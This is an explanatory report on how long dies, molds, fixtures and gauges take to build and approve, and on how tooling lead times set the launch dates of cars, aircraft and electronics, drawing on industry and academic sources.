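The first three weeks are longer than ZetarMold's range because this customer takes several days to answer each question. The correction loops include time for the customer to read the measurement reports. A textured surface on the base might add another week or two.

Suppose the shop orders the hot runner at the end of week 3, when the customer approves the design, and the supplier needs six weeks. It arrives at the end of week 9, just in time for assembly. If the shop buys a faster machine and halves the milling time, the first shots still can't happen until week 11, because the hot runner won't arrive any sooner. The shop could gain a week by ordering the hot runner at the end of week 2, if the gate position is already settled.

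In ZetarMold's own, much faster example, a mold with two slides went from an approved part file to approved samples in five weeks. The job needed only one correction, and the customer approved the mold design within the first week.

### What heat and pressure add to a die-casting die

Die casting resembles injection molding, with molten metal, often aluminum, instead of plastic. The toolmaker follows much the same steps, but the die has to withstand harsher conditions.

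*Finite Volume Simulation Framework for Die Casting with Uncertainty Quantification* (2018) simulates a small clamp cast from an alloy at 1,000 K (727 °C) in a die held at 500 K (227 °C). The clamp solidifies in 2.4 seconds. In production, every shot suddenly heats the die's surface, and over thousands of shots the repeated expansion and contraction cracks it.

Die casters therefore use hardened, heat-resistant steels, commonly H13. These steels are slower to cut. ZetarMold estimates that cutting a mold takes 15 to 20 days in P20, a common mold steel, and 20 to 25 days in hardened H13.

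Heat also complicates the fitting, because the slides have to move freely when the die is hot without leaving gaps that let in molten metal. The metal enters so fast that it can trap air and leave pores inside the casting, so the designer adds vents and small overflow pockets. During tryout, the shop has to X-ray castings or cut them open as well as measure the outside, and a bad result may mean moving a gate or changing the cooling. The caster usually needs a trim die as well, to cut off the excess metal.

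Few sources give lead times for die-casting dies alone. Maximum Mold Group's figure of 16 weeks for large tools may include die-casting dies, since the company builds dies up to six feet (1.8 m) square.

### Dies for very large car-body castings

Tesla was the first carmaker to cast large underbody sections in one piece, often called gigacasting. *A Technological Assessment* (Strano, Caroli and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such casting can replace 70 to 80 conventional parts. The presses have a clamping force of 5,000 to 12,000 tons. Ordinary aluminum die casting uses less than 4,000, according to S&P Global Mobility, an automotive research firm.

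A carmaker that casts a section this way no longer needs stamping dies for the parts the casting replaces, or fixtures for welding them together. But the whole section depends on one die. In a conventional body, thin stamped panels flex and absorb small errors. Strano and colleagues point out that a large casting is too rigid to do this, so an error in its shape can carry through to the finished car.

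The metal can also be weaker in some places than in others. Strano and colleagues report that samples from one casting General Motors developed stretched by 1.4% to 7.1% before breaking, depending on where in the part they came from. A die can therefore make a casting that has the right shape but isn't safe in a crash.

The best public account of the correction work is Reuters' *Gigacasting 2.0* (2023), based on five anonymous people familiar with Tesla's methods. A design might need six or more changes. Each change to a large metal test mold could cost $100,000, and remaking the mold from scratch could cost about $1.5 million. Testing a design with metal prototype molds took six months to a year. If that included six changes, each took at most one to two months, because some of that time went into building the mold.

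Tesla turned to 3D-printed sand molds for testing. A supplier could print a new version in hours, and the testing took two to three months. But the aluminum alloys behaved differently in sand than in metal, and often failed Tesla's requirements until specialists changed the alloys, the cooling and the heat treatment. After a successful test in sand, Tesla still has to build the steel production die. It wanted to use the method to cast almost a whole underbody in one piece, but had reportedly paused that plan by May 2024, according to Strano and colleagues.

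Grainger and Worrall's *Unprecedented Speed* describes a faster job, in which a carmaker asked the British foundry in early 2024 for large underbody castings within four months. The foundry says it delivered them. However, a foundry can make castings in sand without a steel die, so the four months may not include building one.

None of these figures covers building a steel production die. MSI took 12 to 16 weeks to make its giant molds for plastic parts, and a die of similar size in harder steel is unlikely to be quicker. A reasonable guess is several months to build the die and several more to correct it.

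The casting machine can take longer to get than the die. S&P Global Mobility reported in 2023 that very large casting machines took several months to build and tune, and that only a handful of companies could make them. A carmaker that already owns one still has to schedule time on it to test a new die. Changing the die takes hours to days, during which the machine makes no production parts.

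## How long do jigs, assembly fixtures and gauges take?

A small workbench fixture or a circuit board test fixture usually takes a few weeks to get. A new welding line for car bodies takes roughly 6 to 18 months, and the largest aircraft jigs have taken about two years. Most of these figures come from sellers or passing remarks in engineering papers, so they are less reliable than the figures for dies and molds.

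### Six points of contact

A loose part can move in six ways. It can slide left and right, forward and back, or up and down, and it can rotate around each of those three axes. A fixture has to stop all six movements to put every part in the same place.

Suppose the toaster's bracket is a rigid block lying on its largest face. Three small pads under that face set its height and keep it from tipping. Two pins against its long side stop it from sliding sideways or turning on the pads. One pin against its end stops it from sliding lengthwise. Engineers call this 3-2-1 location. A fourth pad is unnecessary and would make the bracket rock unless its height was exactly right.

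These six contacts, called locators, only stop the bracket from moving toward them, so clamps have to press it against them. Too much force can deform a delicate part (*Numerical shape and topology optimization of regions supporting the boundary conditions*, 2025). If a clamp bends the bracket during drilling, the bracket straightens when the worker opens the clamp, and the hole ends up in the wrong place. Toolmakers therefore try to put each clamp directly opposite a locator, with solid metal in between.

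A thin panel sags between three pads, so it needs more supports. *Convex Relaxation for Optimal Fixture Layout Design* (2022) uses "N-2-1" location for such parts, where N is the number of supports the main face needs, and treats their placement as a computational optimization problem.

A novice can still load a part backward, leave a metal chip under it or forget a clamp. An off-center pin keeps a reversed part from seating. Sensors can detect whether the part touches each locator and whether each clamp is closed. The toolmaker can wire the drill or welder so that it won't start until every signal is right. Each sensor adds wiring and testing to the job.

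### How errors add up

A welding fixture might hold two car-body panels side by side, each on its own pin, with a planned gap of 4 mm between them. The facing surface of each panel can be up to 0.5 mm out of place, a typical tolerance for critical surfaces in the survey by Hammett and colleagues. We assume each pin can be up to 0.1 mm out of place.

In the worst case, all four errors push the same way:

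0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 mm

The gap could then be anywhere from 2.8 to 5.2 mm. Usually some of the errors cancel. If they are independent, engineers often estimate the likely total by adding the squares and taking the square root:

√(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.72 mm

Perfectly placed pins would lower this estimate only to 0.71 mm, because most of the error comes from the panels. The pin errors are also easier to deal with because they stay the same from car to car. A worker can measure them once and correct them with thin metal spacers called shims.

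This arithmetic assumes rigid parts. *Integrated build* (Gerth and Baron, 2003) explains that sheet metal assemblies are often more accurate than it predicts, because the clamps pull a slightly wrong panel close to its proper shape before the welds fix it there. A European carmaker described in the paper reworked the dies for an inner door panel through nine tryout cycles. The share of measured points within tolerance stayed between 55% and 65%, yet the assembled doors improved. Part of the panels' error remained in the doors as stress in the metal instead of as a wrong dimension. Thick, stiff parts don't bend to fit, so their errors do add up.

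### A bench fixture

The fixture that holds the toaster's shell and base while a worker drives the screws might be the size of a shoebox. An engineer designs it around computer models of the two parts and chooses standard clamps from a catalog. A machinist cuts the base plate and locators. A toolmaker then assembles the fixture, measures the positions of the locators and adjusts them, and a worker tries it on a few toasters. Assuming two days each for design and machining, and one day each for assembly (including measurement and adjustment) and the trial, the fixture takes six working days.

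Buying the fixture can take much longer. Brownbill and Roberts, who work for the aircraft tooling maker Electroimpact, write in *Development of a Low-Cost, High Accuracy, Flexible Panel Indexing Cell* that even basic custom-made components typically take four to eight weeks, while mass-produced components arrive in days. Their cost estimates date from January 2020. A bench fixture needs similar machined parts, so four to eight weeks is a reasonable guide. Stratasys, which sells 3D printers, also gives a conventional lead time of weeks for small jigs used in car plants.

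Surveys of bench-fixture lead times are hard to find. If six days of work take four to eight weeks to deliver, most of that time is presumably spent waiting, as it was for molds. A factory with its own toolmaker and a free milling machine could avoid much of the wait.

### A car-body welding line

Assembly Magazine's *EV Manufacturer Automates Body-in-White Assembly* (2024) describes a welding station that the automation company Comau built for the Chinese carmaker Hycan. The main pieces of a body arrive loosely held together by tabs. Supports and clamps fix the body from below, and two large frames called gates close in from the sides, pressing with up to 50 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of five metric tons. Up to 18 robots then make more than 100 welds in a few seconds. Each car model needs its own pair of gates, and the station can store six pairs.

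A whole line can contain hundreds of fixtures, according to the Stellantis engineers Imholz and Prat (2025) in *Stellantis Increases Efficiency of Body-in-White Assembly*. Engineers have to settle the order of assembly before they can design the fixtures, because the order determines which parts each fixture holds. By simulating one assembly, Imholz and Prat's team cut it from six steps to five and used 20% fewer robots. They say that making such a large change after the concept was frozen would have delayed the car.

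The line builder then machines the locators, builds the frames, measures every fixture, connects the clamps and sensors, and programs the robots. Builders often run the line in their own plant, then take it apart and reinstall it at the carmaker's. Modern Body Engineering's *Automotive Assembly Automation Systems*, an undated page from a seller of such lines, gives 6 to 12 months for most programs but does not define the start or end of that period. Rayhoo's 2026 figure is 12 to 18 months from order to final delivery, but it covers dies as well as welding lines. There seems to be no current public figure for a single welding fixture.

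Carmakers can sometimes switch to a new model by replacing only part of a line. Toyota's *Section 1. Development of Diverse Vehicle Lineup and Expansion of Domestic Sales*, part of the company's official history, says that until the early 1980s a redesign stopped a body line for two to four weeks while workers replaced its special machinery. That time covered only installation, after the new machinery had been designed and built. On the flexible line that Toyota introduced in 1985, workers had to change only the equipment specific to the redesigned model. By 2004, a newer Toyota line needed just one pallet, the frame that holds the body's panels in place, for each type of car, CNN Money (2004) reported.

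### An aircraft assembly jig

Aircraft parts are large and flexible, but have to line up very precisely. Builders usually weld a steel framework bigger than the part and attach locators to it. They set each locator with a laser tracker, which measures the position of a small reflector. Weather can also affect the alignment, because steel expands as it warms. Brownbill and Roberts found that their jig stayed at an even temperature unless someone left the outside doors open for a long time.

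The longest lead times come from two papers about Airbus wings, *Reconfigurable Flexible Tooling for Aerospace Wing Assembly* (Millar and Kihlman, 2009) and *Reconfigurable Assembly System Design Methodology* (Jefferson, Benardos and Ratchev, 2015). The shortest comes from CompositesWorld's *Reconfigurable Tooling Roundup* (2017), which describes a small research fixture made from adjustable supports.

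| Tool | Date | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large assembly fixture, including design and installation | 2009 | Can exceed 24 months | Millar and Kihlman |
| Additional main wing fixture, to raise output | 2015 | Up to 24 months | Jefferson and colleagues |
| Adjustable panel jig, moved by motors | January 2020 | 12–18 months | Brownbill and Roberts |
| Adjustable panel jig, moved by hand, with built-in position readout | January 2020 | 9–14 months | Brownbill and Roberts |
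| Adjustable panel jig, moved by hand and set with a laser tracker | January 2020 | 4–10 months | Brownbill and Roberts |
| Small research fixture with eight supports | 2017 | Delivered in 4 weeks, built in 3 days | CompositesWorld |

CompositesWorld also gives 24 months as an example for conventional aircraft fixtures, but all three sources may be repeating the same rule of thumb. The panel-jig figures are rough estimates from a company that sells such jigs, made for a paper that recommends the cheapest version, which is also the simplest to build. A semi-skilled operator sets it with ordinary wrenches and the laser tracker, and Brownbill and Roberts estimate that switching to another panel would interrupt production for less than half an hour.

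Design changes cause much of the difficulty. *Flexapods* (2010), a paper on tooling at the aircraft maker Saab, says that the early versions of a new aircraft change often and that a welded framework is awkward to adapt. The builder must either wait for the final design and deliver the jig late, or start early and risk getting some of it wrong.

*Determinate Assembly of Tooling Allows Concurrent Design of Airbus Wings* (Hartmann, Meeker and colleagues, 2004) describes a partial way around this that Airbus and Electroimpact found for the A380. The jigs had to hold the wing skins and the stringers, the long strips that stiffen the skins. On the earlier A340-600, workers had to align more than 2,000 points on site. For the A380, the team mounted a couple of hundred boards on the jigs, each with accurately placed pegs, and fitted small plates onto the pegs to hold the stringers. The team could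 build the framework and boards from preliminary data and leave only the plates until the wing design was final.

To make this work, the wing and jig designers agreed on how far each stringer could still move or change shape. The first jigs were ready, checked and loaded with parts six weeks after the final design release. That is far quicker than two years, but most of the tooling already existed by then, and the six weeks do not include the time spent on the framework and boards.

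### An electronics test fixture

A circuit-board test fixture often has a bed of spring-loaded pins. When the operator puts a board on it and closes the lid, each pin touches a metal spot on the board, and a tester checks the circuit through the pins.

ACDi's *Understanding Test Fixtures in Electronics Manufacturing* gives a lead time of two to four weeks for a circuit board test fixture. The supplier uses the board's design files to decide what to test, lays out the pins and board supports, makes the fixture and connects it to the test software. Bester PCBA's *Test Coverage That Pays Back* gives the same range, counted from final board design, and up to six weeks for complex boards. Bester's *Bed-of-Nails Fixtures as a Service* gives one to three weeks for a simple modular fixture and six to ten weeks or more for a heavy custom fixture or a demanding test program. Both companies sell electronics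 manufacturing, and none of these pages has a date.

While the factory waits for a pin fixture, it can assemble boards and test them with a flying-probe machine, whose moving arms touch the test points one after another and need no custom fixture. Bester PCBA's *The $40,000 Paperweight* says this takes three to six minutes per board, compared with seconds using a pin fixture. At an extra four minutes each, 1,000 boards need about 67 more machine hours, which is less than the wait for a fixture. For 100,000 boards, the extra time is about 6,700 hours, or nine months on one machine running day and night.

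### Proving a fixture with real parts

Engineers can design a fixture from a computer model of the part, but they can't prove it works until they have real parts. For car bodies, they need parts from the production press. Gerth and Baron report that a panel's dimensions often change by 0.5 mm or more when its die moves from the tryout press to the production press. A welding fixture adjusted to fit the earlier panels may then need adjusting again.

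They estimate that this tuning takes about six months for a complex body. Engineers move clamps, locators and welds until the finished bodies are consistent enough. Gerth and Baron compared the plans for two 2001 models, one from a Japanese carmaker and one from a European carmaker. The Japanese carmaker planned to finish trying out the dies in its own plant about six months before production started, which left time to tune the dies and welding fixtures together. The European carmaker was still trying out dies ten weeks before production started, and had finished testing the welding fixtures before those dies began their tryout on the production presses.

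If a carmaker allows 26 weeks for tuning and the final panels arrive eight weeks late, it can start production on time after 18 weeks of tuning and accept more variation in the first cars, or it can postpone the start. Ordering the fixtures earlier would not recover those eight weeks. Chrysler used its first pilot build, about 35 weeks before volume production, to look for faults in tooling and gauges as well as in parts, according to *The Process Assurance Body Build Systems Tooling Build / Plate Build* (Rosink, Reynolds and Moulton, 1998).

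A late design change can affect many tools at once. Perez (2022) explains in *There is no "just" in body-in-white vehicle structure design and engineering* that moving one hole in a body part may affect the dies, gauges, welding fixtures, clamps and grippers. Even a change of metal or thickness requires trials on 10 parts, then 30, then 150, which the factory has to run without disrupting current production.

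### Gauges and optical scanning

A gauge for a car panel, usually called a check fixture, holds the panel in a fixed position next to a reference surface. An inspector measures the gap between the two with thin metal strips or a probe. The toolmaker has to make the reference surface more accurately than the panel, then measure the gauge itself before anyone can rely on it. The public sources don't include dated lead times for gauges alone. Gauges are built much like fixtures, so a reasonable guess is a few weeks for a small one and a few months for a large one.

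Optical scanning can replace the reference surface, because a computer compares the scanned panel with its design. All five companies in Hammett and colleagues' 2008 survey used scanning, but four still built conventional check fixtures. The fifth approved parts by scanning and used only cheap fixtures to hold them. It still needed these because a flexible panel's shape depends on how it is supported. For panels between press operations, Hammett and colleagues suggested temporary holders, which a shop could make from fiberboard.

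Scanning took more operator time per panel than using a check fixture with probes, unless a robot moved the scanner. The company that relied on scanning measured only six panels to approve a die, while suppliers typically had to measure 30 to 35. Scanners have become faster since 2008, so more companies may now do without conventional gauges, but a comparable recent survey is hard to find.

### Which tools matter most for novices?

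Small jigs, bench fixtures, simple gauges and electronics test fixtures are the most useful tools for a company redesigning work for inexperienced people. They let a beginner work without measuring or judging, as the drill jig did, and most take only weeks to get. A simple gauge is also easier for a beginner to use than a scan, unless software interprets the scan.

Some ways of helping assembly workers require little precision tooling. In 2002 Toyota began testing a system in which one group of workers collects the parts for each car and sends them to the assembly line as a set. According to Toyota's *Section 7. The Functions that Supported Globalization*, the assemblers no longer had to choose parts and learned their jobs sooner. The method was especially useful when the plant changed models.

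Welding car bodies without robots would still require accurate fixtures, because people can't hold large panels in position to within half a millimeter. A carmaker might need new fixtures even for an unchanged car, since a station built for 18 robots may leave no room for a person to reach the welds.

Aircraft would be harder still. Attaching the A380's wing panels involves about 180,000 holes, and aircraft companies have historically relied on many highly skilled workers to build wings, according to Assembly Magazine's *Automating Wing Panel Assembly*. One alternative is to make the parts with full-size holes already in them. Mechanics then no longer have to adjust each aircraft skin by hand, fill the gaps behind it, drill it, remove it and reinstall it, according to Assembly Magazine. But the holes in separately made parts have to line up, so the manufacturer has to change how it designs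 and makes those parts as well as the jig that holds them.

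## How is a finished tool approved for production?

After a tool makes good parts, the supplier must show the customer that the tool will keep making them. The test runs and measurements for a simple part may take only about a week, but the whole approval usually takes longer. One supplier to carmakers quotes three to five weeks for a complete file.

### Why one good part is not enough

In the first section's example, the mold for the toaster base made its first acceptable part in week 17. An experienced technician may have spent all morning adjusting the press to get it. In production, the mold will run for whole shifts, with new batches of plastic and operators who also have other work to do.

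Checking a single part also gives little information about how much the parts vary. If one part in ten is bad, a part picked at random has a 90% chance of being good, but the chance that 30 such parts are all good is only about 4%.

### The Production Part Approval Process

Carmakers and their suppliers use the Production Part Approval Process, or PPAP. The Automotive Industry Action Group, a trade group, publishes the manual, *Production Part Approval Process (PPAP) 4th edition* (2006). The manual requires a supplier to show that it understands the customer's requirements and can meet them consistently in a real production run at the quoted rate. According to Quality Magazine, the car industry's next quality standard, tentatively due in 2027, will probably keep the procedure.

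The full file has 18 elements, according to the training firm Quality-One. The supplier draws a diagram of the process, analyzes how each step could fail and lists the checks that will catch failures. It adds measurements, material results and a one-page warrant for the customer to sign. The customer chooses a "level" that sets how much of the file it requires. In Gore's *PPAP (Production Part Approval Process) Overview*, an undated page from a maker of vents for cars, Level 1 requires little more than the warrant and a marked drawing, while Level 3 requires everything.

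Camaco's *Die Design & Build Standards* (2025) lists the physical evidence that this car-parts maker requires for a new stamping die. The toolmaker first runs 300 pieces. Inspectors measure every dimension on six of them and use 30 for a capability study, which compares the variation between parts with the tolerance. An outside laboratory certifies the metal. The toolmaker must also show that the gauge gives consistent readings, including when different people use it. The die then goes to Camaco's plant for another 300-piece run. The toolmaker remains responsible for fixing problems through a start-up run of at least 10,000 pieces or a full coil of metal.

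These runs are short. At an assumed 30 strokes a minute and one part per stroke, 300 pieces take ten minutes and 10,000 take under six hours. Molding 300 toaster bases at one every 30 seconds would take two and a half hours. Setting up the press and measuring the parts can easily take longer than making them.

A run at rate tests whether the whole production process can make enough good parts in the time available. Under General Motors' *Run at Rate (GP-9)* (2008), the default length is the number of hours the supplier has contracted to work each day. A factory that has promised 1,000 good toaster bases a day but makes 900 falls short, even if all 900 are perfect. The customer can also take parts from this run for its dimensional checks and other tests, according to Assembly Magazine.

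The result also depends on who is working. If novices will staff the line, a run at rate with the factory's best operators won't show whether the novices can keep up.

PPAP is a customer's requirement, and industries other than automotive don't have to use it. Gore tells makers of construction, mining and farm equipment that the automotive rules don't apply to them. A toaster company could use a shorter procedure, though it would still need some evidence that its parts will fit together.

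### How the capability index works

The usual measure of capability is an index called Cpk:

Cpk = (distance from the mean to the nearer tolerance limit) ÷ (3 × standard deviation)

The standard deviation measures how widely the parts spread around their mean. At a Cpk of 1.33, the nearer specification limit is four standard deviations from the mean, and at 1.67, which Camaco requires, it is five.

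Suppose the toaster's shell should be 180 mm wide, give or take 0.5 mm. One die makes shells with a mean width of 180.1 mm and a standard deviation of 0.07 mm. The nearer limit is 180.5 mm, which is 0.4 mm from the mean:

0.4 ÷ (3 × 0.07) ≈ 1.90

That die passes. Another die has the same standard deviation, but its shells have a mean width of 180.3 mm:

0.2 ÷ (3 × 0.07) ≈ 0.95

This die fails, although nearly all its shells are within tolerance. If the widths follow a bell curve, about two shells in 1,000 are too wide. A sample of 30 would probably contain none of them, but the index still gives a warning.

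The toolmaker could rework the failing die to bring the mean closer to 180 mm. Alternatively, the customer could change the target to 180.3 mm and keep the same tolerance, which would raise the Cpk to 0.5 ÷ 0.21, or about 2.38, with no rework of the die. Changing the target makes sense if the wider shell still fits the base.

The accuracy of the index depends on how many parts are measured. A standard deviation estimated from 30 parts can easily be off by 10 or 20%, and one estimated from six parts by a third.

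### What carmakers accepted in 2008

Hammett and colleagues asked three North American carmakers and two die suppliers how they approved stamped parts. Their answers refer to Ppk and Pp, two measures closely related to Cpk. Ppk has the same formula as Cpk but uses the standard deviation of all the measured parts together, while Cpk uses the variation over short periods. Pp compares the spread with the full width of the tolerance and ignores where the mean is.

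| Company | Panels measured at the die shop | Index required there | Panels measured at the production plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmaker A | 6 | None | 9, from three runs |
| Carmaker B | 30, from two runs | Pp above 1.33, mean within tolerance | 30, from two runs |
| Carmaker C | 10 | Ppk above 1.33 | 30, from one run |
| Die supplier 1 | 30–35 | Pp and Ppk above 1.67 | Not applicable |
| Die supplier 2 | 36 | Pp and Ppk above 1.67 | Not applicable |

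The official guideline was to measure 100 panels from a run of 300 and reach a Ppk above 1.67. None of the companies measured that many. The carmakers also set looser limits for parts they stamped themselves than for parts from their suppliers.

The companies estimated that they approved more than 90% of parts only after changing at least one tolerance or target. Earlier studies suggested that 40 to 60% of a part's dimensions would need such a change to reach a Ppk of 1.67. A certificate showing a Ppk of 1.67 may therefore mean that the customer changed the tolerances or targets until the part passed. These changes were often reasonable, because most of the dimensions that failed did no harm to the finished body.

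Hammett and colleagues defended the small samples because panels from a single stamping run vary little. A few are enough to find the mean, and measuring 100 adds little. Measuring a few panels from several runs, as Carmaker A did, is more useful because the setup may change between runs. This argument is convincing for stamping but weaker for work in which a person positions each part by hand, since the result can vary from one piece to the next.

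The survey covers only five companies, and practice may have changed since 2008. But Camaco's 2025 rules still combine a 300-piece run with a 30-piece capability study, which is close to what the suppliers reported then.

### Functional build

If most off-target dimensions do no harm, correcting all of them wastes time. The Center for Automotive Research reported in 2002 that about half of the stamped parts at American carmakers had never passed the production part approval process (PPAP), according to University of Michigan researchers. Most of those parts still went into car bodies that met their specifications.

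Functional build is a way of deciding which errors to leave uncorrected. The team first checks that the parts are close to their design, often within two or three times the normal tolerance. It then joins them into a trial assembly and measures the assembly. The production fixtures often aren't ready yet, so the team usually needs a special fixture for the trial.

If the assembly is wrong, the team can rework the die for either the off-target part or the part it joins. It can also adjust the assembly fixture, which the center says is often the quickest and cheapest solution. If the toaster's shell is 0.3 mm too wide, for example, moving a locator on the fixture might take an hour, while another round of die rework could take days or weeks.

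The center gives no figure for the weeks saved. Avoiding three correction loops on a car-body die, at a little under two weeks each, would save five or six weeks. Some of this saving comes from deciding earlier, because under the conventional method the toolmaker reworks the die until the shipping deadline and the carmaker then often accepts the remaining errors anyway.

The main risk is that parts that fitted in the trial assembly may stop fitting once the die moves to its production press. Some errors also can't be corrected during assembly, such as a body side whose edge isn't parallel to the door. Hammett and colleagues call the critical dimensions where such errors occur "hard points" and advise getting all of them, and 80% of the other dimensions, within tolerance before the trial.

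Problems can also appear years later, if a shop makes a replacement die from the original design and the new parts don't match the off-target ones that the factory has adapted to. Hammett and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a digital record of the average accepted part and checking later production against it.

For thin panels, the time saved probably justifies these risks if the team identifies the hard points first. Stiff parts tolerate less error because clamps can't pull them into place. The people who will do the job should also build some of the trial assemblies, since an experienced fitter may manage to fit together parts that a beginner couldn't.

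American carmakers had tried functional build by 2002 with limited success, and the center blamed organizational problems more than technical ones. Toolmakers strongly supported functional build, but they stood to gain from doing less rework.

### First article inspection for aircraft parts

Aircraft companies often make too few of a part to justify a 300-piece trial, so they rely instead on first article inspection under the AS9102 standard. The current version, Revision C, dates from June 2023, according to the International Aerospace Quality Group's register (IAQG (2026)).

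The defense company L3Harris explains the procedure in its *Supplier First Article Inspection Requirements* (2024). The supplier takes a representative part from the first production run and checks every dimension, specification, test and note in the design. An inspector numbers each requirement on the drawing and records a result beside each number. The supplier also collects certificates for the raw material and for processes such as plating. When L3Harris asks for a first article inspection, the supplier can't ship any parts until L3Harris approves the report.

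First article inspection checks a single part more thoroughly than PPAP does, but it can't show how much parts vary. BSI's *Aerospace series — Quality systems — First article inspection requirements* (2024) explains that the inspection is meant to test the production process, and that later parts still need their own acceptance checks. Aerospace has separate standards for controlling variation and for its own production part approval process.

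L3Harris requires a new inspection when a supplier changes its tooling, materials, process, inspection method or factory in a way that could stop the part from meeting its requirements. A new cutting program or a two-year break in production can also trigger one. The supplier doesn't always have to repeat the full inspection. If a shop replaces the drill jig for a bracket, inspecting only the holes may be enough. Moving the job to another factory can affect every dimension, so it would probably need a full inspection.

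Revision C also changed the test for when to reinspect. IAQG's *9102 Summary of Changes* (2023) explains that suppliers used to ask whether a change could affect the part's fit, form or function. They now ask whether it invalidates any earlier results or leaves the part with a characteristic the earlier inspection didn't represent. Boeing requires a written record of this decision and of who authorized the change.

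Minor tool repairs usually require less checking. The ammunition maker General Dynamics OTS (2018) asks only for a first-piece check after them, but has stricter requirements for major repairs, new machines and even moving a machine within the factory.

Temporary tooling can lead to a second round of approval. L3Harris requires suppliers to report any interim tools or fixtures used for the first article, and it may ask for another inspection once the final ones are in place. A company that starts production with soft tooling to save time should allow for a possible second inspection in its schedule.

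### How much of the time is paperwork and waiting?

In the toaster example, approval took three weeks, from week 17 to week 20. The schedule below shows how those 15 working days might be spent. All the durations are assumed, and the mold is already at the factory.

| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| Setting up the press and molding 300 parts | 1 day |
| Measuring parts and checking the gauge, while a laboratory tests the plastic | 3 days |
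| Run at rate | 1 day |
| Completing the documents | 3 days |
| Waiting for the customer's review and answering questions | 7 days |

The physical tests take only five of the 15 days. If the factory prepared its documents during the tests and the customer signed on the last day, approval would take one week. But if the capability study failed, the toolmaker would have to correct the mold and repeat the run, and faster paperwork would not shorten that work.

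Published durations rarely separate these activities. Gore quotes one week for Level 1 and three to five weeks for Levels 2 to 4. Its vents are an established product, so most of that time is probably paperwork and waiting, though some files also need new measurements. For first article reports, iFactory's *First Article Inspection (FAI) Explained* gives 5 to 15 business days on paper and 1 to 4 days with digital records. These figures are weak evidence because iFactory sells software and presents an outdated version of AS9102 as current.

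Some of the waiting comes from the way customers organize the work. Göransson and Huynh (2025), in *Streamlining APQP and PPAP for Enhanced Supplier Quality*, interviewed staff at a global manufacturer. Responsibility for tasks was scattered across departments, people used the computer systems inconsistently, and some lacked training. The study didn't measure how many days these problems added.

A customer can skip some of the wait by accepting parts before it finishes approving them. Gore offers a waiver that lets it send the first shipment early in this way, and customers may relax their rules further in a crisis. But a waiver doesn't speed up the physical tests. A 1,000-hour corrosion test takes six weeks, so a customer whose part needs one has to either wait for the result or use the parts without knowing whether they will rust.

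## How does tooling set the date of a car, aircraft or electronics launch?

A factory can't start production until every essential tool is ready. For a new car, the last one ready has often been a die for the body. New Chinese electric-car makers now go from concept to start of production in about 24 months, roughly half the time older carmakers take, but faster tooling explains only one to four months of the difference. Airliners take much longer, and certification can delay them for years after the tools work. A simple electronic product can plausibly go from its first test build to production in about six months.

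### Why the slowest tool decides

Suppose a launch needs 100 different tools, and each has a 98% chance of being ready on time. If the delays are independent, the chance that all 100 are on time is:

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

If a launch needs 100 tools and each independently has a 98% chance of being on time, only about 13% of such launches would have every tool on time. On average two tools would be late, and the launch would have to wait for both. A toaster that needs ten such tools would have an 82% chance of having them all on time. To give the 100-tool launch a 90% chance, each tool would need a 99.9% chance of being on time.

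Real delays often share a cause. One late design change or overloaded toolmaker can hold up dozens of tools. The chance that every tool arrives on time is therefore higher than 13%, but when something goes wrong, many tools are late together.

Variation between tools also adds time, because the launch has to wait for the slowest one. If the lead times of the 100 tools follow a bell curve with an average of 30 weeks and a standard deviation of three weeks, the slowest tool will take about 37.5 weeks on average. Halving the standard deviation without changing the average could bring the launch forward by almost four weeks.

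Most launches need both slow and quick tools, so many tools have slack, meaning they can be late without delaying anything else. The toaster's base mold took 14 weeks from the released design to the first acceptable part. If the screwdriving fixture takes six weeks and the company orders it on the same day, the fixture can run eight weeks late before it delays the launch.

A company can also launch without a late tool if it has a substitute. A soft mold could make the toaster's knobs for the first few months. Few factories have a substitute for a door-panel die, because shaping thousands of doors by hand would take too long.

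### Starting dies before the design is final

*Product Development in the World Auto Industry* (Clark, Chew and Fujimoto, 1987) compared 29 projects at 20 carmakers, all for cars introduced between 1980 and 1987. Every project was an entirely new model or a redesign with more than half its parts new. The study measured lead time from the start of concept work to market introduction, so tooling takes up only part of it.

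They found that the dies for outer body panels were on the critical path, so they looked closely at when die work began.

| | Japan (12 projects) | United States (6) | Europe (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lead time | 42.6 months | 61.9 months | 62.6 months |
| Die design began | Before the first prototype was complete | After it | After it |
| Die cutting began | Before the last prototype was complete | After it | After it |
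| Releases of drawings to die engineers | 3 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Engineering changes, as a share of body-die cost | 10–20% | 30–50% | 10–30% |
| Projects introduced late | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 3 |

Changes to the body made up a smaller share of die cost in Japan than in the United States, even though Japanese shops started cutting dies earlier and a change can ruin a die that the shop has already begun to cut.

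Clark and colleagues attribute this to how the engineers shared information. Japanese body engineers sent die engineers preliminary drawings and kept talking to them informally, so the die engineers could warn them early about a shape that would be hard to make. American engineers relied more on formal releases and large meetings, so die engineers were more often surprised. European companies overlapped their work the least. They had fewer surprises than the Americans, but their projects took just as long.

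Among the Japanese projects, those with more overlap between stages tended to finish sooner (correlation −0.64). In the American and European projects combined, the correlation was 0.12, which was not statistically significant. Overlap seems to help only when the people doing the later work hear about changes quickly, though 12 projects is a small sample.

Early die work explains at most part of the 20-month Japanese lead. The Japanese cars were smaller and cheaper on average, and suppliers did more of the engineering. After adjusting for such differences, Clark and colleagues estimated a lead of about 12.5 months. They used die work as a sample of how companies coordinated their engineers generally, and did not estimate how many months early die work saved. The carmakers also chose which projects to submit, and tended to choose successful ones.

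The researchers also studied what happened after production began at 12 of the companies. Japanese carmakers took one month on average to go from the start of production to the start of sales, compared with two months for European carmakers and four for American ones. The Japanese companies returned to normal quality in 1.4 months, while the American companies took 11 months and the European ones 12. A carmaker can therefore start production on time and still need about a year to return to normal quality.

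Clark and colleagues estimated that each day of delay in launching a very successful car could cost nearly $1 million in profit, in 1987 dollars.

### Car development in 2025 and 2026

American and European carmakers later partly caught up. *International Comparison of Product Development Performance in the Automotive Industry* (Fujimoto, 1996) reported that they had adopted some of the same methods, and that Japanese carmakers had cut their times further with three-dimensional design software.

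Chinese companies are now the fastest. McKinsey's *Racing to EV production* (August 2025) gives approximate figures for each stage from concept to the start of production.

| Type of carmaker | Styling and design validation | Engineering, tooling and testing | Preparing the factory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New electric-car maker | 10 months | 5 months | 9 months | 24 months |
| Mass-market | 28 | 7 | 10 | 45 |
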